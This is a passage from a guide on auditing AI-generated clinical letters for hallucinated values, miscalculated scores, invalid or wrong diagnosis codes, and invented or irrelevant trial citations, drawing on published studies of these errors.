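If the June letter has "HbA1c 8.9%" with no date, the auditor should record the January result as attached to the wrong time.

Software often makes the same mistake. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) examined a test in which language models calculate clinical scores from patient notes. When a note described several encounters, the models sometimes took a value from the wrong admission. Kwon and colleagues built a system that searches the record tables. In a sample of its errors, the most common fault was stopping the search before it had enough evidence.

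In *EHRCon* (2024), an earlier dataset from the same group, 56% of the discrepancies between notes and tables involved time, and 58% of those were exactly one hour, possibly because of the record system. An auditor can reasonably log one-hour differences separately and count them as errors only when the order of events matters, for instance when a blood sample has to come before a dose.

### Words that imply a value

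"Elevated", "anaemic" and "improved" describe numeric results without giving the numbers. To check "anaemic", the auditor has to find the haemoglobin result and apply a clinical definition. Under the World Health Organization's usual limits, a haemoglobin of 12.5 g/dL counts as anaemia in a man (below 13) but not in a woman who is not pregnant (below 12). For "elevated", the best reference is the laboratory's own normal range, printed beside the result, because ranges differ between laboratories. Kwon and colleagues' annotators looked up criteria in medical references and asked doctors about difficult cases.

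To check a claim that a value has "improved", the auditor needs at least two results and has to know whether a higher or lower value is better. A lower HbA1c is usually better, while a higher estimate of kidney function is better. In the example above, "HbA1c has improved since January" is supported because it fell from 8.9% to 7.7%. The 9.4% result in March contradicts "HbA1c has fallen steadily since January". If the record held only the May result, both sentences would be unsupported. "HbA1c improved on metformin" adds a claim about timing, so the auditor also has to check when the patient started the drug.

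### Recalculating scores

The auditor compares a calculated score in the letter with any score in the source, then recalculates it from the patient's details. If the letter repeats a miscalculated score from the source, the auditor records the error in the log of source faults. If the source has no score, the letter's score counts as supported only when its inputs are in the source and produce the same total.

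An auditor can easily recompute CHA₂DS₂-VASc, the stroke risk score that Awan and Raza found miscalculated in one of their scenarios. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease and female sex, and two for an earlier stroke or similar clot. It also gives one point for ages 65 to 74, or two for age 75 and over. A 76-year-old woman with high blood pressure and diabetes therefore scores 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. If the record does not mention whether she has had a stroke, 5 is the minimum and the auditor should note the missing information.

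A score of 4 in this patient's letter may come from counting her age as one point instead of two. It may also be correct under CHA₂DS₂-VA, a newer version without the point for sex. The auditor should check which version is named in the letter before recording an error.

Versions matter for kidney function too. Laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and report it as an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, the 2021 version of the widely used CKD-EPI equation is:

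```
eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age
```

For a 65-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL, the 2021 CKD-EPI equation gives an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) of 142 × 0.643 × 0.667, or 61 mL/min/1.73 m². The 2009 version gives 57 before its adjustment for Black patients, which the 2021 version dropped. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when eGFR stays below 60 for three months, so the choice of equation could affect whether this man appears to have it.

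The auditor's own calculator can also be wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the calculators behind the test's answer key. One used 0.7 instead of 0.9 in the 2021 kidney equation for men, which would turn the 61 above into 45. Another swapped two digits in the molecular weight of bilirubin, which builds up in liver disease, so 35 µmol/L converts to 1.92 mg/dL instead of 2.05 and the patient loses a point on the Child-Pugh liver score. A misspelled field name removed the points for liver disease from another score without an error message. Auditors should therefore test a calculator on cases worked out by hand, including values just above and below each threshold.

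The test accepts answers within 5% for equations and requires an exact match for point scores. A 5% margin is too loose for auditing letters, because for an eGFR of 61 it would accept values from 58 to 64, which fall on both sides of the cutoff of 60.

Automated checks work better when a language model finds the inputs and ordinary code does the arithmetic. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, tried this on 1,100 cases from a corrected version of the same test. A small model trained for the task gave the right answer in 69.5% of cases when it did everything itself, and in 86.7% when it only extracted the inputs and passed them to code that a larger model had written. For one patient, an 87-year-old man who weighed 48 kg and had a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, the code used the Cockcroft-Gault formula for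 kidney function, (140 − 87) × 48 ÷ (72 × 1.4), and correctly got 25.2 mL/min.

The model extracted 97.5% of the inputs correctly, but one wrong input can make a whole score wrong. Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 involved a wrong input. For example, the answer key listed one patient as having high cholesterol because he took atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The model did not, so his HEART score, which estimates risk in people with chest pain, came out as 4 instead of 5. An auditor might accept the model's score because the missing point rests on an inference, though a reasonable one, like inferring diabetes from metformin.

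The other 66 wrong answers had correct inputs. In one, the code searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", the same substring fault that affects drug names. It therefore converted a hydrocortisone dose as if it were cortisone and gave 4.89 mg, where the answer key had 6.029 mg. The key also looks slightly off. The usual hydrocortisone-to-dexamethasone factor of 0.0375 gives 6.11 mg, while 6.029 mg fits a factor truncated to 0.037. Krohn-Grimberghe had listed early rounding in the steroid converter among the test's faults. Calculations should keep all decimals until the final step.

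Language models can also invent values when extracting them from clinical notes. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which two models, both now old, extracted cognitive test scores from notes. GPT-4 produced three hallucinated values and Llama 2 produced 27. The comparison favoured GPT-4 because the reference answers were GPT-4's own output, corrected by humans. An auditor who uses a model to extract values should require it to quote the passage behind each number.

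### A checker built from rules

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that uses no generative model. It breaks a hospital summary and the patient's record into short statements with four parts: entity, attribute, value and time. "Creatinine was 1.2 mg/dL on admission" becomes creatinine, laboratory result, 1.2 mg/dL, admission. The checker finds these parts using medical term recognition software, standard vocabularies such as RxNorm, and cue phrases such as "diagnosed with".

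It then pairs each statement in the summary with the one in the record that is closest in meaning, however weak the resemblance, and applies six checks:

- **Negation:** one statement affirms what the other denies.
- **Implication:** something that should accompany a fact is missing, such as antibiotics for pneumonia.
- **Time:** events appear in a different order.
- **Mutual exclusivity:** two states cannot both hold at once, such as being on a ventilator and breathing room air unaided.
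- **Numbers:** the value or unit differs.
- **Presence:** an important fact in the record is missing from the summary.

A statement that fails any check receives the label "not supported". Since the implication and presence checks look for omissions, the label covers both omissions and hallucinations.

Zeba and colleagues tested the checker on 3,786 statements from 104 summaries of intensive care patients at one Boston hospital. They report a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82, but these figures describe how well it recognises correct statements. The full counts, two of which follow from the published rates, are less flattering:

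| | Checker passed it | Checker flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement was supported | 2,340 | 502 |
| Statement was unsupported | 288 | 656 |

The checker missed 288 (31%) of the 944 unsupported statements. Of the 1,158 statements it flagged, 43% were false alarms. Its accuracy was 79%, but a program that passed every statement would have scored 75%. Clinicians had reviewed the extracted statements beforehand, so a fully automatic version might do worse.

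The researchers also removed the checks one at a time and found that the numerical check mattered most: without it, recall (the share of correct statements that pass) fell from 0.82 to 0.66. This drop is hard to reconcile with the design they describe. If failing one check is enough to flag a statement, removing a check can only let more statements pass, so recall cannot fall. The result is weak evidence of how much the numerical check contributes.

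The numerical check requires the value and unit to match, and Zeba and colleagues describe no conversion or rounding. A summary that gives HbA1c as 53 mmol/mol would apparently fail if the record gives it as 7.0%, although the two are equivalent. Repeated results are a more serious problem. If a summary gives an old creatinine result as the latest one, the program could match it to the old entry and pass it. The time check may not catch this error, because it compares the order of events and the summary gives only one result.

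The four parts also leave out where a value came from, so a temperature taken at home but recorded as a clinician's observation could pass every check if the number were correct. Anyone adapting this design should add a field for the value's origin, convert units before comparing values, and select the right result by date before comparing wording.

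## Checking diagnosis codes

A diagnosis code in a generated document has to pass three tests, in this order:

1. **Existence:** the code is in the release of the code system in force on the date of service.
2. **Match:** the code is identical to the one in the source, if the source has one.
3. **Meaning:** the code's official description fits the condition that the record documents.

The existence check comes first because a code that is not on the official list has no description to compare with the patient's condition. The match and meaning checks are separate because the code in the source may itself be wrong. The table shows how the results combine for a hypothetical patient with chronic kidney disease and an eGFR (estimated kidney function) of 48, which indicates stage 3a (code N18.31).

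| Code in the source | Code in the letter | Exists | Matches | Fits | How to record it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N18.31 | N18.31 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Supported |
| N18.31 | N18.35 | No | No | Not applicable | Contradicted, with a note that no such code exists |
| N18.31 | N18.32 | Yes | No | No | Contradicted |
| N18.32 | N18.32 | Yes | Yes | No | Supported, with an entry in the log of source faults |
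| N18.32 | N18.31 | Yes | No | Yes | Contradicted, with an entry in the log of source faults |
| None | N18.31 | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Reasonable inference |

In the fifth row, the letter has the right code, but the model changed it, and a clinician should still see that change before the letter goes out.

### Looking up the code

A program can run the existence test without human judgement, because it only has to find an exact entry in a published list:

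```
function code_exists(code, system, date):
    release = the release of that system in force on that date
    entry = the entry in release identical to code
    return true if there is an entry, and it is active and billable
```

Whether a code is valid depends on the date, because code lists change. A new release of ICD-10-CM, the American version of ICD-10, takes effect every 1 October, sometimes with additions the following April. Until the end of September 2020, N18.3 was the complete code for stage 3 kidney disease. The next release split it into N18.30 (stage 3, unspecified), N18.31 (stage 3a) and N18.32 (stage 3b), and kept N18.3 only as a heading. An auditor who uses today's list will therefore wrongly reject N18.3 in a 2019 letter, and one who uses a list from before October 2020 will wrongly accept it in a 2026 letter. The correct list for a hospital stay is the one in effect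 on the day of discharge. For a prior authorization letter, it is the one in effect on the planned date of treatment, so a letter written in September may need a code from the October release.

The program also has to reject codes that are only headings, because only codes at the lowest level of the ICD-10-CM hierarchy are valid for billing (Yuan, Shing and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*). M62.83 means "muscle spasm", for example, but an insurer needs a code such as M62.830, "muscle spasm of back".

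A program has to look up each diagnosis code in ICD-10 as well as check its format. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) reports a small test in which models got 3 of 25 codes right. Some of the wrong answers, such as Z99.999W, looked like codes but do not exist in ICD-10. The models also tended to put comments and notes in the code field, so the program has to separate the code from any surrounding text before looking it up.

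### Invented codes in SNOMED CT

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), Born, Kambhatla and colleagues measured how often models invent codes in SNOMED CT, the clinical terminology. They gave hospital discharge summaries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and checked every code the models produced against the March 2025 American release. They used four settings, and each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest result among the three models.

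| Setting | The model's task | Non-existent, of all codes written | Non-existent, of distinct codes | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | Find each medical term, give its exact position in the text and write its code from memory | 12.2–18.8% | 19.5–55.0% | 2.2–9.5% |
| Mention | The same, but without the exact position | 10.9–17.8% | 24.9–34.5% | 31.8–55.3% |
| Oracle span | Write codes from memory for terms that the researchers had marked | 13.6–19.3% | 34.5–52.5% | Not applicable |
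| Retrieval | Find the terms, then choose each code from five that a search had found | 0–0.003% | 0–0.02% | 23.3–25.5% |

The paper's headline range of 20% to 55% counts each distinct code once, which makes the problem look larger than it does in the output itself. If a model writes the correct code for high blood pressure 90 times and ten different invented codes once each, invented codes make up 10% of all the codes it wrote but 91% of the distinct ones. An auditor who wants to know how many codes in a document are false needs the percentage of all codes written.

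Many of the invented codes were for abbreviations of blood tests, such as MCV and RDW, which describe red blood cells. Many of these errors were avoidable, because the answer key had a real code for most of the terms that led to the most invented codes.

Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet wrote one each, and a program could have blocked both by accepting only codes from the candidate list. But retrieval also lowered recall, the share of the expected codes that a model found. Compared with the mention setting, recall fell from 55.3% to 25.5% for Claude Opus, from 45.0% to 23.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 31.8% to 25.2% for Claude Sonnet. Precision fell further, from around 70% to between 16% and 20%.

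This makes errors harder for an auditor to catch, because a simple lookup finds invented codes, but someone has to read the record to find a real code that does not fit. However, the harm is probably smaller than the drop suggests. When Born and colleagues gave partial credit for codes close in meaning to the expected ones, the retrieval setting scored highest of the four for every model, so many of the codes counted as wrong were close to the expected ones.

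The search may also have been weak. It returned only five candidates and compared each term with the official names in SNOMED CT, but an abbreviation such as "MCV" looks nothing like its official name. Born and colleagues did not try to tune the search.

*Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with a different search. The study used the International Classification of Primary Care, a much smaller system with about 1,300 categories, and tested 437 short expressions in Brazilian Portuguese taken from real searches. The search covered 73,563 terms, including everyday words and acronyms, and gave the models 10 to 200 results to choose from. Most of the 33 models almost never returned an invalid code. The best model had an F1 score of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for taking the first search result.

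The models' main weakness was that they tended to assign a code when none fitted, instead of leaving the answer blank. For instance, "inguinal" (relating to the groin) is too vague to code by itself. An auditor should therefore look closely at codes attached to vague wording, even when the software can choose only from a list of real codes.

Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system. They used that system to relabel the test documents, which they acknowledge favours their own product. It scored an F1 of 90%. The precision and recall figures depend on the new labels, so they are less trustworthy than the counts of non-existent codes, which depend only on the official release.

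### Check digits

Every SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit, which the Verhoeff algorithm calculates from the digits before it. Only one of the ten possible check digits is right for each code, so a random number has about a one in ten chance of passing. The check also catches every change to a single digit and every swap of two different neighbouring digits. For example, the code for high blood pressure is 38341003. If a model writes 38341004 or 38314003, a program can reject the number without looking it up.

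In Born and colleagues' tables, between 96% and 99% of the distinct non-existent codes broke a formatting rule, usually the check digit rule. (Their conclusion gives the figure as about a third, but this seems to be the share of all distinct codes, including real ones.) This is higher than the 90% expected from random numbers, possibly because models often write codes very close to real ones, which the check-digit formula is especially good at catching.

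The check digit helps to explain why a lookup failed, but it does not replace the lookup. A number with a wrong check digit has never been a SNOMED CT code anywhere, while one with the right check digit that is missing from the American release may belong to another edition. All three models mixed in codes from other organisations' extensions, including those of Britain's National Health Service and the American healthcare company Kaiser Permanente.

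Retired codes also have valid check digits. Without retrieval, they made up between 3.6% and 4.7% of the distinct codes. The release still lists them but marks them as inactive, so a program that checks only whether a code is listed will accept them.

When told to use SNOMED CT, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave codes from LOINC, a separate system for laboratory tests and measurements. For MCV, it gave one LOINC code that does mean MCV and another that means maximum tumour size. An auditor should therefore record which system a code comes from before calling it invented.

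ICD-10 codes have no check digit, and a small slip often produces another real code, an error the existence test cannot detect. For example, writing N18.32 instead of N18.31 changes one character and records a more advanced stage of kidney disease.

### Real codes for the wrong condition

Yu (2025), in *Hybrid-Code v2*, distinguishes two kinds of error: codes missing from the official list, and real codes for conditions that the patient does not have. In Yu's system, a language model and a database of coding rules propose ICD-10 codes, and each code then goes through five checks:

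- whether it is on the official list
- whether the text contains evidence for it
- whether the text denies the condition
- whether the condition is current
- whether it conflicts with another code

The first and last are exact lookups. The other three rely on phrase patterns and a model's measure of similarity, so they can fail. Yu guarantees only that the system will never output a non-existent code.

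Two of Yu's examples show why the meaning test is hard to automate. For "History of atrial fibrillation. Patient reports no palpitations", Yu's answer is no code, because the condition is in the past. For "history of asthma presenting with acute exacerbation", Yu's answer includes a code for current asthma. A program that treats "history of" as a sign of past illness will get the asthma example wrong. The atrial fibrillation answer is debatable, since doctors often write "history of" about a condition the patient still has.

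Yu's numbers are less useful than the distinction, because some of them contradict each other. In a test on 5,000 hospital cases, the system produced no non-existent codes, and 88% of its codes were correct. With some randomness in GPT-4's answers, 18% of its codes were reportedly non-existent and 90% were correct. With the randomness turned off, the reported figures were 9% and 92%. Neither pair of figures is possible, because a non-existent code cannot be correct and the pairs add up to 108% and 101%.

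When Yu turned off only the check for denied conditions, the share of non-existent codes rose from zero to 8%, which is also puzzling because the lookup should still have blocked them all. The answer key is noisy too, because Yu converted it from the older ICD-9 system, and only about a quarter of that system's codes have an exact equivalent in the newer one. Yu works for a company that sells healthcare software.

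One of the paper's examples gives N18.3 as the correct code for stage 3 kidney disease. Since October 2020, the correct code has been N18.30 when the record doesn't give a more precise stage. A system that never invents codes can still produce one that an insurer will reject.

In correcting their pulmonary hypertension scenario, Awan and Raza replaced I27.0 with I27.21. Both codes are valid, but I27.0 is for primary pulmonary hypertension and I27.21 is for a secondary form, so the right choice depends on what caused the patient's condition.

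### When the model chooses the code

*Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 on 29 invented kidney cases. The prompt asked for a letter of up to 350 words and told the model to choose "the most specific and appropriate code(s)". Two reviewers assessed each letter separately, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers also checked the cited trials and found that some were the wrong ones.

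The diagnosis codes were wrong in six of the 29 letters (20.7%). With so few letters, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 10% and 38%. The most common error was N18.32, the code for stage 3b, in cases with an eGFR of about 46 to 50. The stages are as follows, with eGFR in mL/min/1.73 m²:

| Stage | eGFR | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 or more | N18.1 |
| 2 | 60 to 89 | N18.2 |
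| 3a | 45 to 59 | N18.31 |
| 3b | 30 to 44 | N18.32 |
| 4 | 15 to 29 | N18.4 |
| 5 | Below 15 | N18.5 |

An eGFR of 46 is above the cutoff of 45, so the patient is in stage 3a, as is a patient with an eGFR of 50. The model had the eGFR in its input and only needed to compare it with the cutoff. A program can make this comparison reliably, so kidney disease is one of the few conditions for which software can do much of the meaning test.

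A person still has to review cases near a cutoff, because the 2009 and 2021 eGFR equations can put the same patient in different stages. The auditor should use the eGFR in the record rather than recalculate it with a different equation. American coding rules require coders to take the stage from the clinician's written diagnosis, not from a laboratory value, so if the clinician wrote "stage 3b" and the eGFR is 48, the auditor should ask the clinician.

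Another letter contained two codes that contradict each other. The patient had granulomatosis with polyangiitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and the disease had reached the kidneys. The letter listed both the code for the disease with kidney involvement and the code for the disease without it. Both codes exist, so a program that checks them one at a time will miss the contradiction. It can catch the error if it also flags pairs of neighbouring codes whose descriptions differ only in "with" and "without".

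Models do much better when they only have to copy a code. Awan and Raza put the diagnosis code in every prompt, and all three of their models scored at or near the maximum for reproducing codes, drug names and doses. The two studies used different models, cases and scoring, so supplying the code may not explain the whole gap. It is also slightly unclear whether ChatGPT-5 saw the codes, because Aiumtrakul and colleagues mention that each scenario "included" a coded diagnosis. If it did, some of its errors were copying mistakes rather than poor choices of code. Still, a clinic that already has the right code in its records has little reason to let a model choose another.

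### Using a model to check the meaning

Many wrong codes are close to the right one. Yuan and colleagues compared models' codes for outpatient notes with codes assigned by two experts, whose disagreements were settled by arbitration. With a simple prompt, the best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 score of 43.0 out of 100. The score rose to 53.8 when they also accepted codes that matched the right one up to two levels higher in the hierarchy. Typical near misses had the wrong side of the body or a complication the patient did not have.

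Yuan and colleagues then added a verification step:

1. A model writes codes for the note.
2. A program collects related codes for each one, such as those under the same heading and those that the official index links to it.
3. A model reads the note again and picks the best code from the list.

In one case, a patient had pain in the left knee, but the model wrote M25.561, the code for the right knee. The program added M25.562, the code for the left knee, to the list, and the model chose it. In another case, the correct code was R79.9, an unspecified abnormal blood finding, but the model wrote R78.71, an abnormal level of lead. Verification changed it to R78.9, which was closer but still wrong.

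The table shows F1 scores for the whole process. The last column gives the score a perfect choice from the same list would have achieved.

| Model | Without verification | With verification | With a perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, with extra training | 56.9 | 57.6 | 67.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (earlier version) | 55.6 | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| PLM-ICD, an older coding model | 24.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 |

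Yuan and colleagues report an improvement of up to 16 points, but they are comparing the first figure for Claude 3 Haiku with the verified score after extra training, and the training accounts for nearly all of the gain. Verification alone added at most 5.6 points and did not improve the strongest untrained model. These models are now old, and newer ones may choose better, but the last column shows a limit that better choices cannot overcome, because the right code may never reach the list if the first code is in the wrong part of the hierarchy.

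In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues gave a model lists that always contained the right code. The model picked it 82.2% of the time when it saw only the descriptions, and 78.9% when it saw only the codes. Descriptions also help human reviewers, because "Pain in right knee" is much easier to spot as an error than M25.561. A reviewer should see the official description of the code in the letter, the descriptions of neighbouring codes and the relevant passage from the record.

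Some errors break coding rules that the code descriptions do not contain. The models in this study often coded a symptom as well as the disease that explained it, such as difficulty walking in a patient with a displaced spinal disc. They also coded suspected conditions, although outpatient coders should use only confirmed diagnoses. A person who knows the rules has to make these decisions, and trained coders may disagree about them, so the auditor should treat a model's assessment of a code's meaning as a suggestion and have a person check a sample of the codes it marked as correct.

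### Billing codes that nobody supplied

In Awan and Raza's study, 22 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45 letters and 23 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's contained CPT or HCPCS billing codes, but none of GPT-4o's did. The prompt apparently supplied no codes, so the two models must have reproduced them from training data or made them up.

Awan and Raza treat the codes as a desirable feature. They counted how many letters included codes but do not report checking whether the codes were correct. Their hallucination check excluded billing codes, so a letter with an invented one could have passed and also been counted as more complete than a letter with no code.

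An auditor can still run the existence test on these codes, using the CPT or HCPCS release for the planned date of treatment. The match test does not apply because the source has no billing code. For the meaning test, the auditor compares the code's description with the treatment in the request.

Suppose the invented esketamine letter had included the HCPCS code G2083. This is a real code for a visit at which a patient takes more than 56 mg of esketamine under supervision, while G2082 covers doses of up to 56 mg. The scenario gives no dose, so the auditor can confirm that G2083 exists and is for the right drug, but not that it is the right code of the two. The auditor should record it as unsupported and ask the clinic for the dose. Even with the dose, the clinic has to check which code this insurer accepts, because billing rules for the drug vary between insurers.

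It is safer not to let the model choose codes. Awan and Raza recommend that software add billing codes from a maintained database after the model has written the letter. The auditor can then compare each code with its database entry, just as with a diagnosis code that the clinic supplied.

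## Checking trial citations and references

Every valid diagnosis code appears on an official list. Medical evidence has no such list, and a letter can cite a real trial that has nothing to do with the drug it requests. An auditor should therefore ask four questions about each citation, in this order:

1. Was the citation in the source data?
2. Does the cited work exist?
3. Do its details match the published record?
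4. Does it support the sentence that cites it?

| Question | Where to look | What a "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| In the source? | The scenario or record, as the model received it | The model added the citation, so treat it as an outside fact and go on |
| Exists? | PubMed, Crossref, trial registries | The citation is invented, provided the search was thorough |
| Details match? | The work's own entry in those databases | The citation is altered, for example a real paper with the wrong year |
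| Supports the sentence? | The abstract, then the full paper | The sentence is a hallucination, even though the work is real |

A document can copy a citation from the source and still attach a new claim to it. If the scenario names KEYNOTE-024 and the letter adds a survival figure, the auditor has to check that figure against the trial.

### Finding the work

PubMed is the National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. Crossref records DOIs (digital object identifiers), the permanent identifiers publishers give to papers. Trial registries also cover trials that have no paper yet. The best known is ClinicalTrials.gov, where every entry has a number beginning with "NCT". The World Health Organization runs a search portal that covers registries in many other countries.

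If the letter gives an identifier, the auditor should look it up and read the title of whatever it leads to. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that GPT-4o fabricated 35 of 176 citations on mental health topics. The model supplied DOIs for 33 of these, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects. A program that checks only whether a link opens would have accepted all 21.

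A dead link does not prove that a work is invented. In one of the kidney letters written by ChatGPT-5, Aiumtrakul and colleagues found a genuine guideline with a web address that did not work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) search for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed. Across ten models and research agents, 5% to 18% of the addresses were dead, and 3% to 13% were both dead and absent from the archive. Rao and colleagues count that second group as hallucinated and call the figures a lower bound. It seems doubtful that they are a lower bound, because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as hallucinated.

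If the auditor cannot find a reference in PubMed or Crossref, they should search more widely. The reviewers in *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* went on to search Google Scholar and then CNKI, a Chinese database. They labelled an article "fabricated" if they still could not find it, and used a separate label for mentions of guidelines that were too vague to look up. Such mentions made up 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 entries. The reviewers found no fabricated citations from that model, but only five of its citations were specific enough to verify even in part. When a letter supports a treatment only with a phrase like "current guidelines recommend this treatment", the auditor should log the sentence as uncheckable and ask the clinic which guideline it meant.

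### Trials known only by an acronym

Letters often name a trial only by its acronym, as the invented esketamine letter did with TRANSFORM-2, but more than one trial may share an acronym. ASCEND refers to both a trial of aspirin in people with diabetes and a trial of pirfenidone, a drug for lung scarring. The similarly named ASCEND-D tested an anaemia drug in dialysis patients.

Trial numbers need the same care. KEYNOTE-024 and KEYNOTE-042 both compared pembrolizumab with chemotherapy in lung cancer, but KEYNOTE-042 also included patients with much lower levels of PD-L1, the tumour marker doctors use to select patients for the drug. If a model swaps the last two digits, it cites a real trial with different entry criteria, and checking only that the trial exists won't catch the error.

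These steps settle most acronyms:

1. Search PubMed and a registry for the exact acronym, including any number, together with the drug's name.
2. If that finds nothing, search for the acronym alone. The trial may be real but concern another drug.
3. If several trials fit, use the condition and year to choose between them. If that fails, record the trial as unidentified and ask the clinician.
4. If no trial fits, search the manufacturer's website and conference abstracts before calling it invented.
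5. Enter the registry number and the main paper in the audit table, so that the second reviewer checks the same trial.

A registry entry proves only that somebody registered a trial. The trial may have stopped early or found no benefit, so any claim about what it showed needs support from results in a publication or the registry.

### Real trials in the wrong letter

In a letter requesting Velphoro, a phosphate binder that lowers blood phosphate in dialysis patients, ChatGPT-5 cited a trial called INNO2VATE. The trial is real, and its main paper appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, but the trial tested vadadustat, a drug for anaemia. The model may have connected the two drugs because both are for people on dialysis. An auditor who checked only that INNO2VATE exists would have missed the error.

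The letter for nedosiran contained a less obvious error. It relied on data from lumasiran, a different drug for the same rare disease, primary hyperoxaluria, in which the liver makes too much oxalate and the excess damages the kidneys. Both drugs silence a gene, but not the same one. A reviewer who checked only that the evidence concerned the right disease would have accepted it. The letter should have cited nedosiran's own trials, the PHYOX programme.

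Aiumtrakul and colleagues report valid references in 27 of the 29 letters, all except the nedosiran letter and the one with the dead link. They recorded the INNO2VATE error as a false statement, so they apparently counted the Velphoro letter among the 27. Judged by the four questions above, three letters had a faulty citation, and two of those cited the wrong evidence.

Their prompt required at least one reference with a full web address in every letter. Such requirements may make reference errors more common. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems write 36 academic documents and found that stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references.

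Software could have caught both wrong trials. A registry entry lists the drugs that a trial tested, so a program can identify their ingredients and compare them with those of the drug in the request. This check will raise a false alarm when a letter deliberately cites a trial of another drug, perhaps to show that the alternative works less well, but a person can dismiss it quickly.

Even when the cited trial tested the right drug, the auditor also has to check that its patients, dose and outcome match the claim. If a letter claims that a drug prevents kidney failure but the trial measured only protein in the urine, the citation does not support the claim. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, warn that citations unsupported in context can distort eligibility criteria and clinical recommendations, just as fabricated ones can.

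### Invented references in appeal letters

The highest rates of invented references in insurance letters come from the DENIED-AI pilot (McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2026, *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures*). The researchers had Claude 3.5, Nova Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and ChatGPT-4o write appeals for one simulated patient whose insurer had refused a radiology procedure. They tried instructions alone, instructions with examples, and instructions with retrieved reference material. Four radiologists scored the letters without knowing which model or technique had produced them, and the team checked the references.

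The letters contained 44 references. Of the references from the three offline models, 80% were fabricated, compared with 29% from ChatGPT-4o, the online model. Web access probably explains part of the gap. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that general-purpose chatbots without a search tool assemble plausible references from patterns in their training data instead of looking them up.

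ChatGPT-4o did worse on the other measure, the hallucinations flagged by radiologists. They flagged hallucinations in 58% of their assessments of its letters (seven of 12), compared with 25% for the other letters. The radiologists agreed poorly with each other when scoring the letters, so their flags deserve less weight than the reference counts, which anyone can repeat. Even so, a letter with sound references can contain errors elsewhere.

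A letter can also describe the patient accurately but cite papers poorly. *Large Language Models to Help Appeal Denied Radiotherapy Services* (Kiser, Waters and colleagues, 2024) tested appeal letters for 20 simulated patients. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarised the patients' histories without inventing anything, but did poorly at supporting their clinical arguments with real and relevant papers. Giving GPT-4 web search did not solve this. An auditor should therefore report citations separately from facts about the patient.

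All four DENIED-AI models date from 2024, so their 80% and 29% should not be used as rates for current software. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 experiment in which 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations, but some other recent models still did. The auditor should therefore record the model's version and whether it could search the web.

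Newer models seem to have improved more at citing trials that exist than at citing relevant ones. Aiumtrakul and colleagues report two cases of wrong evidence in the ChatGPT-5 letters but no invented trial. Their 29 letters are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that an auditor should spend more time checking whether a cited trial is relevant than whether it exists.

### How automated checkers match records

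A citation checker splits a reference into title, authors, year and journal, searches one or more databases, and scores how closely the best result matches. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, query Crossref and Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine, and use this formula:

```
score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × journal
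```

Each part runs from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match), and a year that is off by one scores 0.5. A total of 0.85 or more earns the label "existing", 0.60 up to 0.85 is "unresolved", and anything lower is "fabricated". These invented cases show how the formula behaves:

| Reference | Title | Authors | Year | Journal | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every detail is right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Existing |
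| The year is wrong by three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | Existing |
| The authors never wrote this paper | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | Unresolved |
| The title only half resembles a real one, and the authors do not match | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Fabricated |

The second row passes even though one of its details is wrong. A citation of INNO2VATE with every detail correct would score 1.00 whatever the citing sentence claimed, because the formula does not include that sentence.

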